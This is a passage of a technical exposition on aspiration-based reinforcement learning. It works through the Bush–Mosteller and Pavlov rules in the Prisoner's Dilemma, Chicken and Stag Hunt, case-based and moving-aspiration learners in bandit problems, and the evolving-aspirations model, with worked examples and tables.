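The model formalizes the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike drew from animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century. The law states that responses become more likely to recur in the same situation if they bring satisfaction and less likely if they bring discomfort. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller expressed this as a rule for updating probabilities in *Stochastic Models of Learning* (1955), and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma ten years later. In 1991, Michael Macy used Rapoport and Chammah's version to show how learners can escape from mutual defection into lasting cooperation (Flache and Macy, 2006, *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*).

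Flache and Macy stress that these learners respond to the association between an action and a payoff, whether or not the action caused the payoff. A learner who cooperates and gets 3 becomes more likely to cooperate again, even though the payoff was good only because the other player also cooperated, and defecting would have earned 4.

### How the probabilities change

After each round, the learner converts its payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

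stimulus s = (payoff − A) / (largest distance between A and any possible payoff).

It then changes the probability p of the action it has just taken. The learning rate l, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the steps:

- if s is positive, new p = p + l·s·(1 − p);
- if s is negative, new p = p + l·s·p.

The other action gets the remaining probability. A positive stimulus raises p by a fraction l·s of the gap between p and 1, and a negative stimulus lowers p by a fraction l·|s| of its current value. The learner has to know the largest distance in the first formula, but not the full payoff table or the other player's action.

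In the example dilemma with A = 2, the largest distance is 2, so payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Suppose that both players cooperate with probability 0.5 and that l = 0.5. One round can go as follows:

- Both cooperate (probability 0.25). Each gets a stimulus of 0.5, which raises its probability of cooperating to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- Both defect (probability 0.25). Each gets a stimulus of −0.5, which lowers its probability of defecting to 0.375. The probability of cooperating again rises to 0.625.
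- Only one defects (probability 0.5). The defector's stimulus of 1 raises its probability of defecting to 0.75, and the cooperator's stimulus of −1 lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.25. Both now cooperate with probability 0.25.

Matching moves therefore make both players more likely to cooperate, even when both have defected, and a lone defection makes both less likely to cooperate. When A = 2, if the players start with the same probability of cooperating, their probabilities stay equal. Matching moves raise this shared probability p to p + (l/2)(1 − p), and a lone defection reduces it to p(1 − l).

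### Self-reinforcing and self-correcting equilibria

Macy and Andreas Flache described two kinds of equilibrium for these learners in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player chooses one action with certainty and both receive more than A, so neither ever changes. With A = 2, mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing equilibrium because it is the only outcome that satisfies both players.

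A self-correcting equilibrium is a pair of probabilities at which the expected change is zero for both players. If a small disturbance moves the players away from it, the expected motion leads them back. Single rounds still move the players, since some payoffs satisfy them and others disappoint them. Macy and Flache's definition did not require the expected motion to lead back. Izquierdo and colleagues adopted the stricter definition because in some games the expected change is zero at a point where even the slightest disturbance sends the players further away.

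With A = 2, the self-correcting point follows from the two formulas for p. Matching moves have a probability of p² + (1 − p)², and a lone defection has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The expected rise and the expected fall are equal when

[p² + (1 − p)²] · (l/2)(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p) · l·p.

Dividing both sides by (l/2)(1 − p) leaves p² + (1 − p)² = 4p², so (1 − p)² = 3p² and

p = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37.

On average, p rises when it is below this value and falls when it is between this value and 1. The learning rate cancels out, so it affects how fast the players approach the value but not the value itself. When both players cooperate with this probability, exactly one defects in about 46% of rounds, both defect in 40%, and both cooperate in 13%. Each player averages 1.73, which is more than the payoff from mutual defection but less than its aspiration of 2.

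### Stochastic collusion

The expected motion leads away from mutual cooperation, but chance can take the players there. Starting from 0.5 with l = 0.5, a run of matching moves raises p to 0.625, 0.72, 0.79, 0.84 and so on. As p rises, the next round becomes more likely to match, and when p is high, nearly all matches are mutual cooperation. Macy called this stochastic collusion. The players make no agreement, but a random run of matching moves makes cooperation a habit.

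Close to full cooperation, p is most likely to rise after a round, but its average change is negative. At p = 0.95 and l = 0.5, matching moves occur with probability 0.905 and raise p to 0.9625. A lone defection occurs with probability 0.095 and cuts p to 0.475. The expected value of p after the round is therefore about 0.92.

The players can also reach a point after which neither defects again. When l = 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation reduces the probability of defecting by a quarter, so the probabilities over successive rounds have a finite sum. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 have a 44% chance of never defecting again. If they do defect, p falls, but they can return to sustained cooperation later. *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) proves that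 the learners converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1.

Convergence here means that p approaches 1. If p starts below 1, it cannot reach exactly 1 in a finite number of rounds, because each positive stimulus closes only part of the gap. Macy and Flache nevertheless reported that up to 100% of their simulation runs locked into cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that rounding errors might explain any run that reached exactly 1.

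Flache and Macy (2002) treated the Bush–Mosteller rule and a learning rule by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev as special cases of a more general model, and found that both predict stochastic collusion in social dilemmas.

### Which aspirations work

Macy and Flache concluded from their simulations that stochastic collusion works only for a limited range of aspirations. Below the range, players can become satisfied with an outcome worse than mutual cooperation, and above it, mutual cooperation leaves them dissatisfied.

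In the example dilemma, the convergence theorem's limits on A are 1 and 3. If A lies between 0 and 1, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy both players, and they may settle on either. With A = 0.5, l = 0.5 and initial probabilities of cooperating of 0.9, Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations ended in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and in mutual defection about 30% of the time. If A is negative, all four outcomes satisfy both players, so even one-sided exploitation can become permanent.

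If A lies between 3 and 4, no outcome satisfies both players, and their probabilities of cooperating never settle. The long-run distribution of these probabilities does not depend on their starting values. With A = 3.5, the expected change in the probabilities is zero when each player cooperates with probability 0.43, which gives each an average payoff of about 1.86.

Even within the range from 1 to 3, some aspirations work much better than others. For these values, the self-correcting point is

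p = 1/(1 + √((A + 1)/(A − 1))).

The table also gives the stimulus from mutual cooperation and the chance that two players with p = 0.9 and l = 0.5 never defect again.

| A | Self-correcting point | Stimulus from mutual cooperation | Chance of never defecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.0007% |

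When A is just above 1, mutual defection hardly disappoints the players, so they spend most of their time defecting and seldom start a run of cooperation. When A is just below 3, they cooperate more often, but a payoff of 3 barely exceeds their aspiration and so reinforces cooperation only weakly. The theorem guarantees eventual cooperation at both A = 2 and A = 2.9, but at 2.9 almost every run of mutual cooperation ends before it can become permanent.

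### Chicken and Stag Hunt

Macy and Flache also studied two other games in which both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may defect out of temptation to exploit a cooperator or out of fear that the other player will defect. Chicken has only the temptation, because cooperating alone yields a higher payoff than mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation yields the highest payoff and cooperating alone the lowest, so the only reason to defect is fear.

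Luis Izquierdo states the result for all three games in his doctoral thesis, *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas* (2008). If A is above the maximin payoff and below R, the learners end up cooperating with probability 1. The maximin payoff is the most that a player can guarantee itself in a single round by choosing one action. It is 1 in the following versions of the games, which use the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 4 in different orders.

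| Game | T, R, P, S | Values of A that lead only to mutual cooperation | What else can last when A is between 0 and 1 | Self-correcting point at A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Between 1 and 3 | Mutual defection | 0.37 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | Between 1 and 3 | One player defecting alone | 0.50 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | Between 1 and 4 | Mutual defection | 0.50 |

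Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium only in Stag Hunt. In the other two games, the learners settle on an outcome in which either could gain by defecting, because a satisfied learner never finds out what else it could earn.

The result extends to a finite population whose members meet in random pairs. If all of them have aspirations in the right range, everyone eventually cooperates, though Izquierdo notes that this takes longer in larger groups.

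In other games also, learners settle on fixed choices only if their aspirations are low enough. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* models agents with fixed aspirations who carry visible markers and try to coordinate. When the aspiration A was no higher than halfway between the lowest and highest payoffs, the agents settled on one action for partners with the same marker and one for partners with a different marker. With higher aspirations, disappointment dominated and their choices stayed partly random.

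### How long cooperation takes

The convergence theorem holds for every learning rate, but convergence can take much longer when the rate is low. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the example dilemma for each of several learning rates, with A = 2 and both players initially cooperating with probability 0.5. At l = 0.5, both players were almost certain to cooperate in nearly every run after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

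The difference comes from the length of the lucky run that the players need. At l = 0.5, each round of matching moves closes a quarter of the gap between p and 1, so seven matching rounds in a row raise p from 0.37 to above 0.9. The chance of such a run is about 3.6%. At l = 1/16, each matching round closes only 1/32 of the gap, so the players need 59 in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion. They can also get there with a few interruptions. This is more likely but still very rare, because at p = 0.8 a round in which only one player defects undoes about seven matching rounds. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the length of the run needed and so roughly squares its probability.

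Slow learners are also more likely to defect again after reaching a high level of cooperation. At p = 0.9, the chance of never defecting again is 44% for l = 0.5 but about 0.14% for l = 1/16, because the slow learners' probability of defecting stays substantial for many more rounds.

Izquierdo and colleagues divide the process into periods, using terms from Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan. In the medium run, slow learners closely follow the expected motion. At l = 1/16, this takes them from 0.5 to within 0.01 of the self-correcting point in about 40 rounds, apart from random fluctuations. In the long run they stay near that point, and in the ultralong run they cooperate. The ultralong run had not begun by the end of the simulation's two million rounds.

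Anyone watching such a pair would conclude that they had settled at 0.37 with an average payoff of 1.73. The theorem correctly states that they will eventually cooperate, but this happens too late for the observer to see. For fast learners, the theorem gives a good prediction after a few hundred rounds. Predicting what two learners will do therefore requires knowing their learning rate and how long they will play, as well as whether A lies in the right range.

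Learning that slows down over time might prevent cooperation altogether. Izquierdo points out that when the steps shrink at a suitable rate, a learning process generally approaches its expected motion in the long run. For the example dilemma with A = 2, the expected motion leads to 0.37. Shrinking steps can rule out the lucky run to cooperation that remains possible, however unlikely, with constant steps.

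Long temporary phases also occur in learning models without a fixed aspiration. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) describe them in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* for players who estimate the value of each action and more often choose the one with the higher estimate. In this model, cooperation itself can be a temporary phase.

### Faster reactions

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is the extreme case of the model, in which l = 1 and every stimulus is either 1 or −1. Players who use it therefore recover from a mistake without relying on chance.

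Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, studied the cases in between. They kept the rule for changing probabilities, with l = 1, but replaced the stimulus by

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)],

where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1 and β sets how steeply it rises. At β = 3, a payoff that is 1 above A already gives a stimulus of 0.995, so the learner almost always repeats its action. In Macy and Flache's version, the same payoff gives a stimulus of only 0.5 when A = 2, before the learning rate reduces its effect further.

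In some of their simulations of changing aspirations, A changed so slowly that it stayed almost fixed. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the players took the wrong action 2% of the time. Pairs whose aspirations started between P and R cooperated much as Pavlov players do within 1,000 rounds, while pairs that started outside this range cooperated little. Reacting strongly to the latest payoff thus removes most of the wait for cooperation, but A still has to lie between P and R.

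Bush–Mosteller learners adjust their behavior gradually, but like Pavlov they still do poorly against unconditional defectors. Against one, a slow Bush–Mosteller learner with A = 2 ends up cooperating about 41% of the time and earns 0.59 per round, while constant defection would earn 1.

### Trembles

A tremble is a rare random mistake in which a player takes the action it did not intend. Izquierdo and colleagues gave each player a small probability ε of trembling in every round. The players still learn from the actions they actually take. Mutual cooperation then cannot last forever, because someone eventually defects by mistake.

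With A = 2, the drop in p after a lone defection again depends on the learning rate. p falls from nearly 1 to about 1 − l, which is 0.5 for l = 0.5 and 0.75 for l = 0.25. At either rate, the chance that p returns to nearly 1 without another lone defection is only 2 or 3%, so p usually falls toward 0.37. Another lucky run soon raises p again for fast learners but takes much longer to occur for slow ones.

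The simulations support this. With ε = 0.001, one of the two players defects by mistake about once every 500 rounds of mutual cooperation. At l = 0.5, mistakes occasionally interrupted cooperation, but the players soon returned to it. At l = 0.25, they usually needed many rounds to recover. More frequent mistakes reduced cooperation further. As ε approaches zero, the pair again spends nearly all of its time near mutual cooperation, but only when the time between mistakes is much longer than the time needed to recover. Very slow learners may need trillions of rounds to recover, so no realistic error rate is low enough for them.

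Trembles have a larger effect with A = 0.5, where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the players. Without trembles, 70% of the pairs that started at 0.9 settled on cooperation. In the simulations, even a small probability of trembling eventually drove average cooperation toward zero. Mutual defection appears to be the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one that remains common in the long run as trembles become very rare. Izquierdo and colleagues inferred this from simulations and left the general conditions for stability to later work.

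The reason is that a single mistake affects the two outcomes differently. Suppose l = 0.5 and both players are cooperating almost with certainty. One of them defects by mistake and gets 4, which cuts its probability of cooperating to about 0.5, so it is likely to defect again soon. The other player gets 0, which is only slightly below its aspiration of 0.5, so it goes on cooperating with a probability of 0.93 and gives the defector more high payoffs. Both can then drift into mutual defection, which satisfies them because its payoff of 1 is above their aspiration.

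If both players are defecting and one cooperates by mistake, that player gets 0 and becomes even less likely to cooperate. The other gets 4 and becomes more likely to defect. Their probabilities of cooperating both rise, to about 0.36, only if they make the mistake in the same round and each gets 3. With ε = 0.01, a single mistake happens about once in 50 rounds and a double mistake about once in 10,000. As ε falls, double mistakes become even rarer relative to single ones.

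Izquierdo connects the result to best replies. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so a player who departs from it loses, while the other player gains and has no reason to change. A departure from mutual cooperation rewards the defector and hurts the player who kept cooperating. With A = 2, mutual cooperation can still survive rare trembles because no other outcome satisfies both players. When the aspiration is low enough that mutual defection also satisfies both players, it displaces mutual cooperation.

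## Moving aspirations in a one-person choice problem

A decision-maker who updates the aspiration level A can learn to choose the best action almost all the time, but only under some updating rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved this for a learner that judges each action by all its past payoffs and occasionally raises A above the best average it has seen. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied a learner that keeps no such record and adjusts A toward the latest payoffs. That learner can keep choosing inferior actions indefinitely.

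### Case-based choice

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler designed case-based decision theory for situations so unfamiliar that people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. The decision-maker remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, an action and a result. To score an action, it takes all the cases in which it chose that action and adds up

similarity of the past problem to the present one × (payoff − A).

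An untried action has no cases, so its score is 0. As long as some action has a positive score, the decision-maker chooses the one with the highest score and ignores untried actions. It tries something new only when every action it has tried has a negative score.

In a bandit, every round presents the same problem, so all the similarities equal 1 and

score of arm i = Nᵢ × (average reward of arm i − A).

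This is the value that Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS) assigns to an arm, before any division by the total number of pulls. RS is therefore case-based choice applied to a repeated problem, and it has the same weakness when A is fixed. With A = 0.5 in the example bandit, the learner may settle on the middle arm. Gilboa and Schmeidler conceded that their decision-maker looks naive and short-sighted when it faces the same choice repeatedly, and they asked whether a sensible way of updating A would fix this.

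### Realistic updating

They call an updating rule realistic if it moves A toward the best average performance so far. In their formal version, the learner sets

new A = w × old A + (1 − w) × highest average reward of any arm so far

before each choice, where w is a number between 0 and 1. If every arm has disappointed, A falls, and if some arm has done better than A, it rises. The learner then recalculates all the scores with the new A, so it also re-evaluates its old payoffs.

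Realistic updating alone does not lead to the best arm. Suppose the three arms of the example bandit always paid 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and A started at 0.5. A learner that tried the middle arm first would be satisfied with 0.6. A would then rise toward 0.6 without exceeding it, so the middle arm's score would stay positive and the learner would never try another arm.

This can still happen with random payoffs, but it is less likely because a run of low payoffs can push the middle arm's score below zero. The table shows a learner with w = 0.25 and an initial A of 0.5 on the usual example bandit.

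| Round | Arm pulled | Payoff | New A | Best arm's score | Middle arm's score | Worst arm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 0.594 | 0 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 3 | Best | 0 | 0.523 | −0.523 | −0.047 | 0 |
| 4 | Worst | 0 | 0.506 | −0.506 | −0.012 | −0.506 |

From round 5 on, this learner always pulls the middle arm. The best arm returned 0 on its only pull, so its score is −A, and the learner will pull it again only if the middle arm's score falls below −A. This never happens because A follows the middle arm's average so closely that even an unbroken run of 0s brings that arm's score less than halfway to −A. In the long run, A converges to the middle arm's mean, 0.6.

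A slower adjustment makes this outcome rarer. With w = 0.9, A takes longer to follow a falling average, and a long losing streak can lower the middle arm's score toward −5.4, after which a single failure no longer excludes the best arm.

### Two ways of staying ambitious

Gilboa and Schmeidler add a second property, ambitiousness, in one of two forms.

A statically ambitious learner starts with a high aspiration level A and then updates it realistically. The first theorem applies to any finite set of arms whose payoffs have finite means and variances. For any probability below 1, a high enough initial A ensures that, with at least that probability, the share of rounds spent on the best arms tends to 1. How high A must start depends on the payoff distributions, which the learner does not know.

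A dynamically ambitious learner interrupts its realistic updating in certain rounds and sets

A = highest average reward so far + h,

where h is a fixed positive number. These rounds never stop coming, but they become so rare that their share of all rounds tends to zero. Rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would do. The second theorem is much stronger than the first. Whatever the payoff distributions and the initial A, the share of rounds spent on the best arms tends to 1 with probability 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

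If the share tends to 1, standard regret per round tends to zero. Total regret can still grow without limit, and the theorems, unlike the regret bounds for Sat-UCB and SELECT, give no rate of convergence.

Under the first theorem, the aspiration A converges to the best arm's mean, except in the unlucky runs the theorem allows for. Under the second, A never converges because the learner keeps raising it, but it is close to the best mean in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

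### Where the proofs use each assumption

The high starting level in the first theorem forces the learner to sample every arm. When A is far above all the payoffs, every pull lowers an arm's score by a similar amount, so the learner roughly takes turns among the arms. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an A above 2 guarantees that no arm gets more than twice as many pulls as another. Assuming finite variance extends this argument to unbounded payoffs, because extreme values are very unlikely during a sampling period of limited length. By the end of that period, each arm's average payoff is probably close to its mean.

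A has to stay high for long enough, which is hard because realistic updating removes a constant fraction of the excess in every round. To ensure 100 pulls of each arm in the example bandit, the proof keeps A above 2 for 600 rounds. Although payoffs never exceed 1, this requires an initial A of about 6 × 10²⁷ when w = 0.9, compared with 3.7 when w = 0.999. The proof's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, but the difference shows how much keeping A high depends on slow adjustment.

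Realism matters after the sampling period. A then approaches 0.8, so further pulls of the best arm hardly lower its score, while each pull of the middle arm lowers that arm's score by about 0.2. The learner pulls the middle arm only when

N(middle) × 0.2 is at most about N(best) × (A − best arm's average).

The term in brackets shrinks to zero, so the ratio of the middle arm's pulls to the best arm's also goes to zero. If A stayed very high instead, all the arms would keep looking almost equally bad and would get similar numbers of pulls.

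In the second theorem, the repeated increases in A have the same effect as the high starting level. Suppose the learner pulled some arm only a finite number of times. That arm's score could never fall below some fixed negative number. Any arm that the learner pulled infinitely often would have a score below −h × Nᵢ whenever the learner raised A, and this bound falls without limit as Nᵢ grows. Eventually the first arm would have the higher score, and the learner would pull it again. This contradicts the supposition, so the learner pulls every arm infinitely often and every average converges to the arm's true mean.

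For example, suppose the learner stuck on the middle arm has pulled it 1,000 times, with an average of 0.6. An increase with h = 0.1 raises A to 0.7 and lowers the middle arm's score to −100. The best arm, with its single failure, has a score of −0.7, so the learner tries it. With w = 0.25, A quickly returns toward 0.6, but the middle arm's score is still about −25, −6 and −1.6 in the next three rounds, so one increase gives the neglected arms several trials.

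The increases must become rare, or the learner would keep choosing worse arms. A learner that always kept A at 0.1 above the highest average would end up with A near 0.9. By the share formula for RS, it would then spend only 67% of its rounds on the best arm. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* instead avoids this with a rule for lowering A that keeps it above the highest average by a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates.

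### Sums for choosing, averages for updating

Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner chooses the arm with the highest summed surplus but updates its aspiration level A from the highest average payoff. They defend using both measures with the example of someone who picks a restaurant every day. If a guest asks for the best restaurant in town, this person names the one with the highest average, but may eat somewhere else tonight if they went there yesterday.

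Using only averages or only sums does not seem to guarantee optimal choice. A learner that used averages both to choose arms and to set its aspiration might never return to an arm with unlucky first payoffs, as can happen under the greedy rule. Choosing by sums prevents this because even a small shortfall adds up over a long record. A learner that used sums for both might have an aspiration that never converges.

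The learner also has to remember the payoffs themselves, not just how satisfying they were at the time. Suppose it judged each payoff only once, against that round's A, and added up the judgments for each arm. A very high initial A could then give the best arm so large a deficit that the learner never chose it again, and the first theorem would fail. The second theorem would still hold, because the repeated increases in A would eventually make every other arm's score lower than the best arm's.

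Both theorems require a finite number of arms. With infinitely many arms and a high A, the learner would keep trying new ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar result to hold for a continuous range of actions, such as prices, if experience with one action also counted toward similar ones. For example, a seller who has charged $20 has some idea of what would happen at $20.01. But Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, showed that the optimality result generally fails when actions are similar to one another. With a concave similarity function, the learner ends up choosing only actions at the extremes of the range, however good the ones in between are.

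### When A follows the latest payoff

The learner that Börgers and Sarin studied has no averages. Each payoff reinforces or deters the action that produced it, depending on whether it exceeds A, and A moves toward the payoffs the learner receives. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a simple learner of this kind changes its probabilities by the Bush–Mosteller rule, with learning rate l and payoff − A as the stimulus. It also updates its aspiration by habituation:

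new A = A + λ·(payoff − A),

where the habituation rate λ is between 0 and 1.

Börgers and Sarin find that a moving aspiration can improve long-run payoffs because it keeps the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best action. They also find that it produces probability matching, in which the learner chooses actions roughly in proportion to their success rates instead of always choosing the best one.

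Two arms are enough to show both effects. In one version, the arms always pay 0.8 and 0.6. In the other, they pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, and otherwise pay 0, like the best and middle arms of the example bandit. The table gives the long-run share of rounds spent on the better arm when l and λ are small.

| Aspiration | Payoffs always 0.8 and 0.6 | Payoffs 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | Almost always 100% | Almost always 100% |
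| Fixed at 0.5 | Almost always 100% | 67% |
| Fixed at 1 | 59% | 59% |
| Moving | 100% | 62% |

When payoffs are constant, updating the aspiration A clearly works better than fixing it too high. If A is fixed at 1, both arms disappoint the learner in every round, and it never settles on one. If A is updated, it falls until it lies between the two payoffs, 0.6 and 0.8. From then on, the better arm satisfies the learner and the worse one disappoints it, so each time the learner tries the worse arm, it becomes less likely to try that arm again.

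Updating also corrects an aspiration that is too low. With A fixed at 0.5, both arms are satisfactory, and a few early choices of the worse arm can become a permanent habit, though this is unlikely when l is small. If A moves, it rises toward 0.6 while the learner pulls the worse arm. The reinforcement fades before the habit becomes permanent, and the learner eventually tries the better arm.

With payoffs of 0 or 1, the moving aspiration works much less well. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two success rates and p is the probability of choosing the first arm, the expected change in p per round is l times

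p(1 − p)(1 − A)(μ₁ − μ₂) + A·[(1 − μ₂)(1 − p)² − (1 − μ₁)p²].

The first term favours the better arm. The second pulls p back from 1, because failures drive the learner away from whichever arm it has used. When A is at rest, it equals the learner's average payoff, pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, both p and A are at rest when p is about 0.62 and A is about 0.72. The learner therefore earns about 0.72 per round, compared with 0.8 for always choosing the better arm and 0.7 for choosing at random.

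The learner cannot stay at p = 1. If it always chose the better arm, its aspiration would be about 0.8, and the one payoff in five that is 0 would fall below that and lower p, while the successes could not raise p above 1. The same happens whenever the best arm's payoff varies, because the aspiration A settles near the mean payoff and some payoffs fall below it. Here a moving aspiration is worse than one fixed at 0, because no payoff can fall below 0.

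In this version of the model, the learner chooses arms only approximately in proportion to their success rates. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, it chooses the better arm 62% of the time, while exact proportionality would give 57%. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses the better arm 75% of the time rather than 80%.

Rivas (2011) defines probability matching slightly differently, as choosing an action with a frequency equal to the probability that it is the best choice in a given round. The two definitions coincide when exactly one of two actions pays off in each round. Rivas proves that reinforcement learning can lead to matching in this sense too. Even when the learner sees what the other actions would have paid, no rule in a broad class that Rivas calls quasi-linear behaves optimally in every environment.

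### Rules that improve on average

Some equally simple rules do move toward the best action. A rule is absolutely expedient if it raises the learner's expected payoff from one round to the next in every environment, and monotone if it raises the probability of choosing a best action. Börgers, Antonio Morales and Sarin characterized such rules in 2004. Oyarzun and Sarin report in *Learning and Risk Aversion* (2011) that a monotone rule must respond linearly to payoffs, so each extra unit of payoff lowers the probability of an unchosen action by the same amount, whether the payoff is high or low.

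A Bush–Mosteller learner violates this condition if A lies inside the range of payoffs, because the slope of the new choice probability against payoff changes at A. For example, if the action just taken had probability p = 0.9, an extra 0.1 of payoff raises the new p by 0.01·l when the payoff is above A, but by 0.09·l when it is below.

It also breaks another condition. When all the actions have the same payoff distribution, a monotone rule must leave their probabilities unchanged on average, since there is nothing to learn. Suppose two arms both succeed with probability 0.8, and the learner has an aspiration of 0.8 and chooses the first arm with probability p = 0.9. The expected change in p is −0.128·l. The learner drifts toward choosing the two arms equally often, only because it tries the first arm more and so has most of its failures there.

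After a disappointing payoff, the Bush–Mosteller rule lowers p by l·(A − payoff)·p. Replacing the last p with 1 − p would repair both faults. The expected change in p would then be

l·p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂),

which always favours the better arm. A has dropped out of this expression, so the aspiration would no longer affect the average direction of learning. But the repaired rule can fail for an action with a small probability. If p = 0.05, l = 0.5 and a payoff falls 0.8 short of A, the rule would subtract 0.38 and leave a negative probability. With a constant l, the rule works at every p only if no payoff is ever below A, and the learner is then never disappointed. This is why the learner with A fixed at 0 does so well in the table.

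Monotonicity guarantees improvement on average only in a single step. The learner may not end up at the best action, because an early run of luck can make an inferior one habitual. Oyarzun and Sarin cite a 1976 result by S. Lakshmivarahan and M. A. L. Thathachar that a class of monotone rules converges to the best action with high probability if learning is slow. Oyarzun and Sarin extend this result to more general payoffs and rules. They also show that which action counts as "best" depends on the shape of the rule's response to payoffs. If the probability of the chosen action is a concave function of its payoff, rising less with each extra unit, the rule favours safe actions over risky ones with the same mean. A slow learner then acts as if it were risk-averse, although it has no beliefs about risk.

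Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009) defend the general approach on more modest grounds in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*. In their model, satisficing leads to optimal long-run behaviour in one class of problems and to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in the rest. The two-armed example fits that description, because the learner with a moving aspiration is optimal when payoffs are constant and still chooses the better arm more often than the worse one when payoffs are random.

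### Averages, experimentation and upward pressure

Both learners update their aspiration A from experience, and their long-run choices differ mainly because they compare A with different things. A Gilboa–Schmeidler learner compares A with averages, in which good and bad luck eventually cancel out. A Börgers–Sarin learner compares A with single payoffs, so even the best arm repeatedly pays less than A, however long the learner plays. Although this learner experiments forever and its aspiration settles at its true average payoff, it never accumulates the evidence that would let it choose the worse arm less often. When payoffs are constant, each payoff equals the arm's average, and this disadvantage disappears.

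Averages do not help with arms the learner does not sample, so the merely realistic learner can stop at 0.6. Upward pressure on A keeps the learner experimenting, but it is not the only way to do so. Robbins's gambler gets the same long-run result without an aspiration, by trying each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times and otherwise using the one with the higher average. In a finite bandit with random payoffs whose distributions do not change, a learner reliably reaches the best arm by remembering averages and continuing to experiment forever, though in a vanishing share of rounds.

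However, a learner who chooses the best arm in the long run may not be learning optimally. Sobel (2000), in *Economists' Models of Learning*, describes a standard result for a player who knows how the arms' qualities are distributed, values early payoffs more than late ones and plans perfectly. This player switches arms only finitely many times and sometimes settles permanently on the inferior one, because learning more is not worth the payoffs lost by experimenting. A dynamically ambitious learner would eventually find the better arm, but the delayed gain may not make up for the payoffs lost along the way.

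Sobel notes that even a tiny constant chance that one arm's quality is redrawn can make it optimal to keep returning to both arms. Sobel also reports that people and mice in two-armed bandit experiments tend to keep switching while favouring the better arm, and suggests that this habit may suit natural environments. A learner that relies on lifetime averages, such as Simple-Sat, adapts slowly when an arm's quality changes. The probability matcher loses a lot in a fixed environment, but it adapts to a change within a few dozen rounds if its learning rate is high enough.

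## Slowly moving aspirations in two-player games

If two players each move A slowly toward their latest payoffs, they end up cooperating most of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever their starting aspirations. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved this in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* for players who remember only their last action, their last payoff and A. In a bandit with random payoffs, a learner with so little memory keeps switching arms, because even the best arm sometimes gives a payoff below A. But in the example dilemma, the same pair of actions always gives the same payoffs, so A can settle exactly at one of those payoffs.

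### The model

In every round, each player does the following:

1. Play the current action and receive a payoff.
2. If the payoff was at least A, repeat the action in the next round.
3. If the payoff was below A, switch with a probability that rises with the shortfall but always stays below 1.
4. Move A slightly toward the payoff by habituation, at a small rate λ.
5. With a small probability, add a tremble, which shifts A at random.

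The limit on switching in step 3 creates inertia, meaning that even a very disappointed player sometimes repeats its action. The examples below use λ = 0.01 and a switching probability of half the shortfall, capped at one half. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, use a switching rule of this shape in a version of the model for any number of players. They describe their version as both developing and correcting the two-player model.

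Trembles affect the aspiration, not the action. If a player's payoff equals its aspiration A, an upward tremble leaves the player dissatisfied, and it may switch actions. After a downward tremble, the player is still satisfied, so it keeps its action while A drifts back up.

### Four resting places and one long-run outcome

Without trembles, the players always settle on one pair of actions, and each player's aspiration converges to its own payoff from that pair. In the example dilemma, they can settle on any of the four outcomes. Both aspirations can settle at 3 under mutual cooperation or at 1 under mutual defection. If one player exploits the other forever, the exploiter's aspiration settles at 4 and the other player's at 0.

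Players can settle even on an outcome that disappoints them at first, because A may fall to the payoff before they switch. This is more likely when λ is larger, because A falls faster. Suppose a player has A = 1.1 and gets 1 every round. The player has a 60% chance of never switching if λ = 0.1, but only a 0.6% chance if λ = 0.01.

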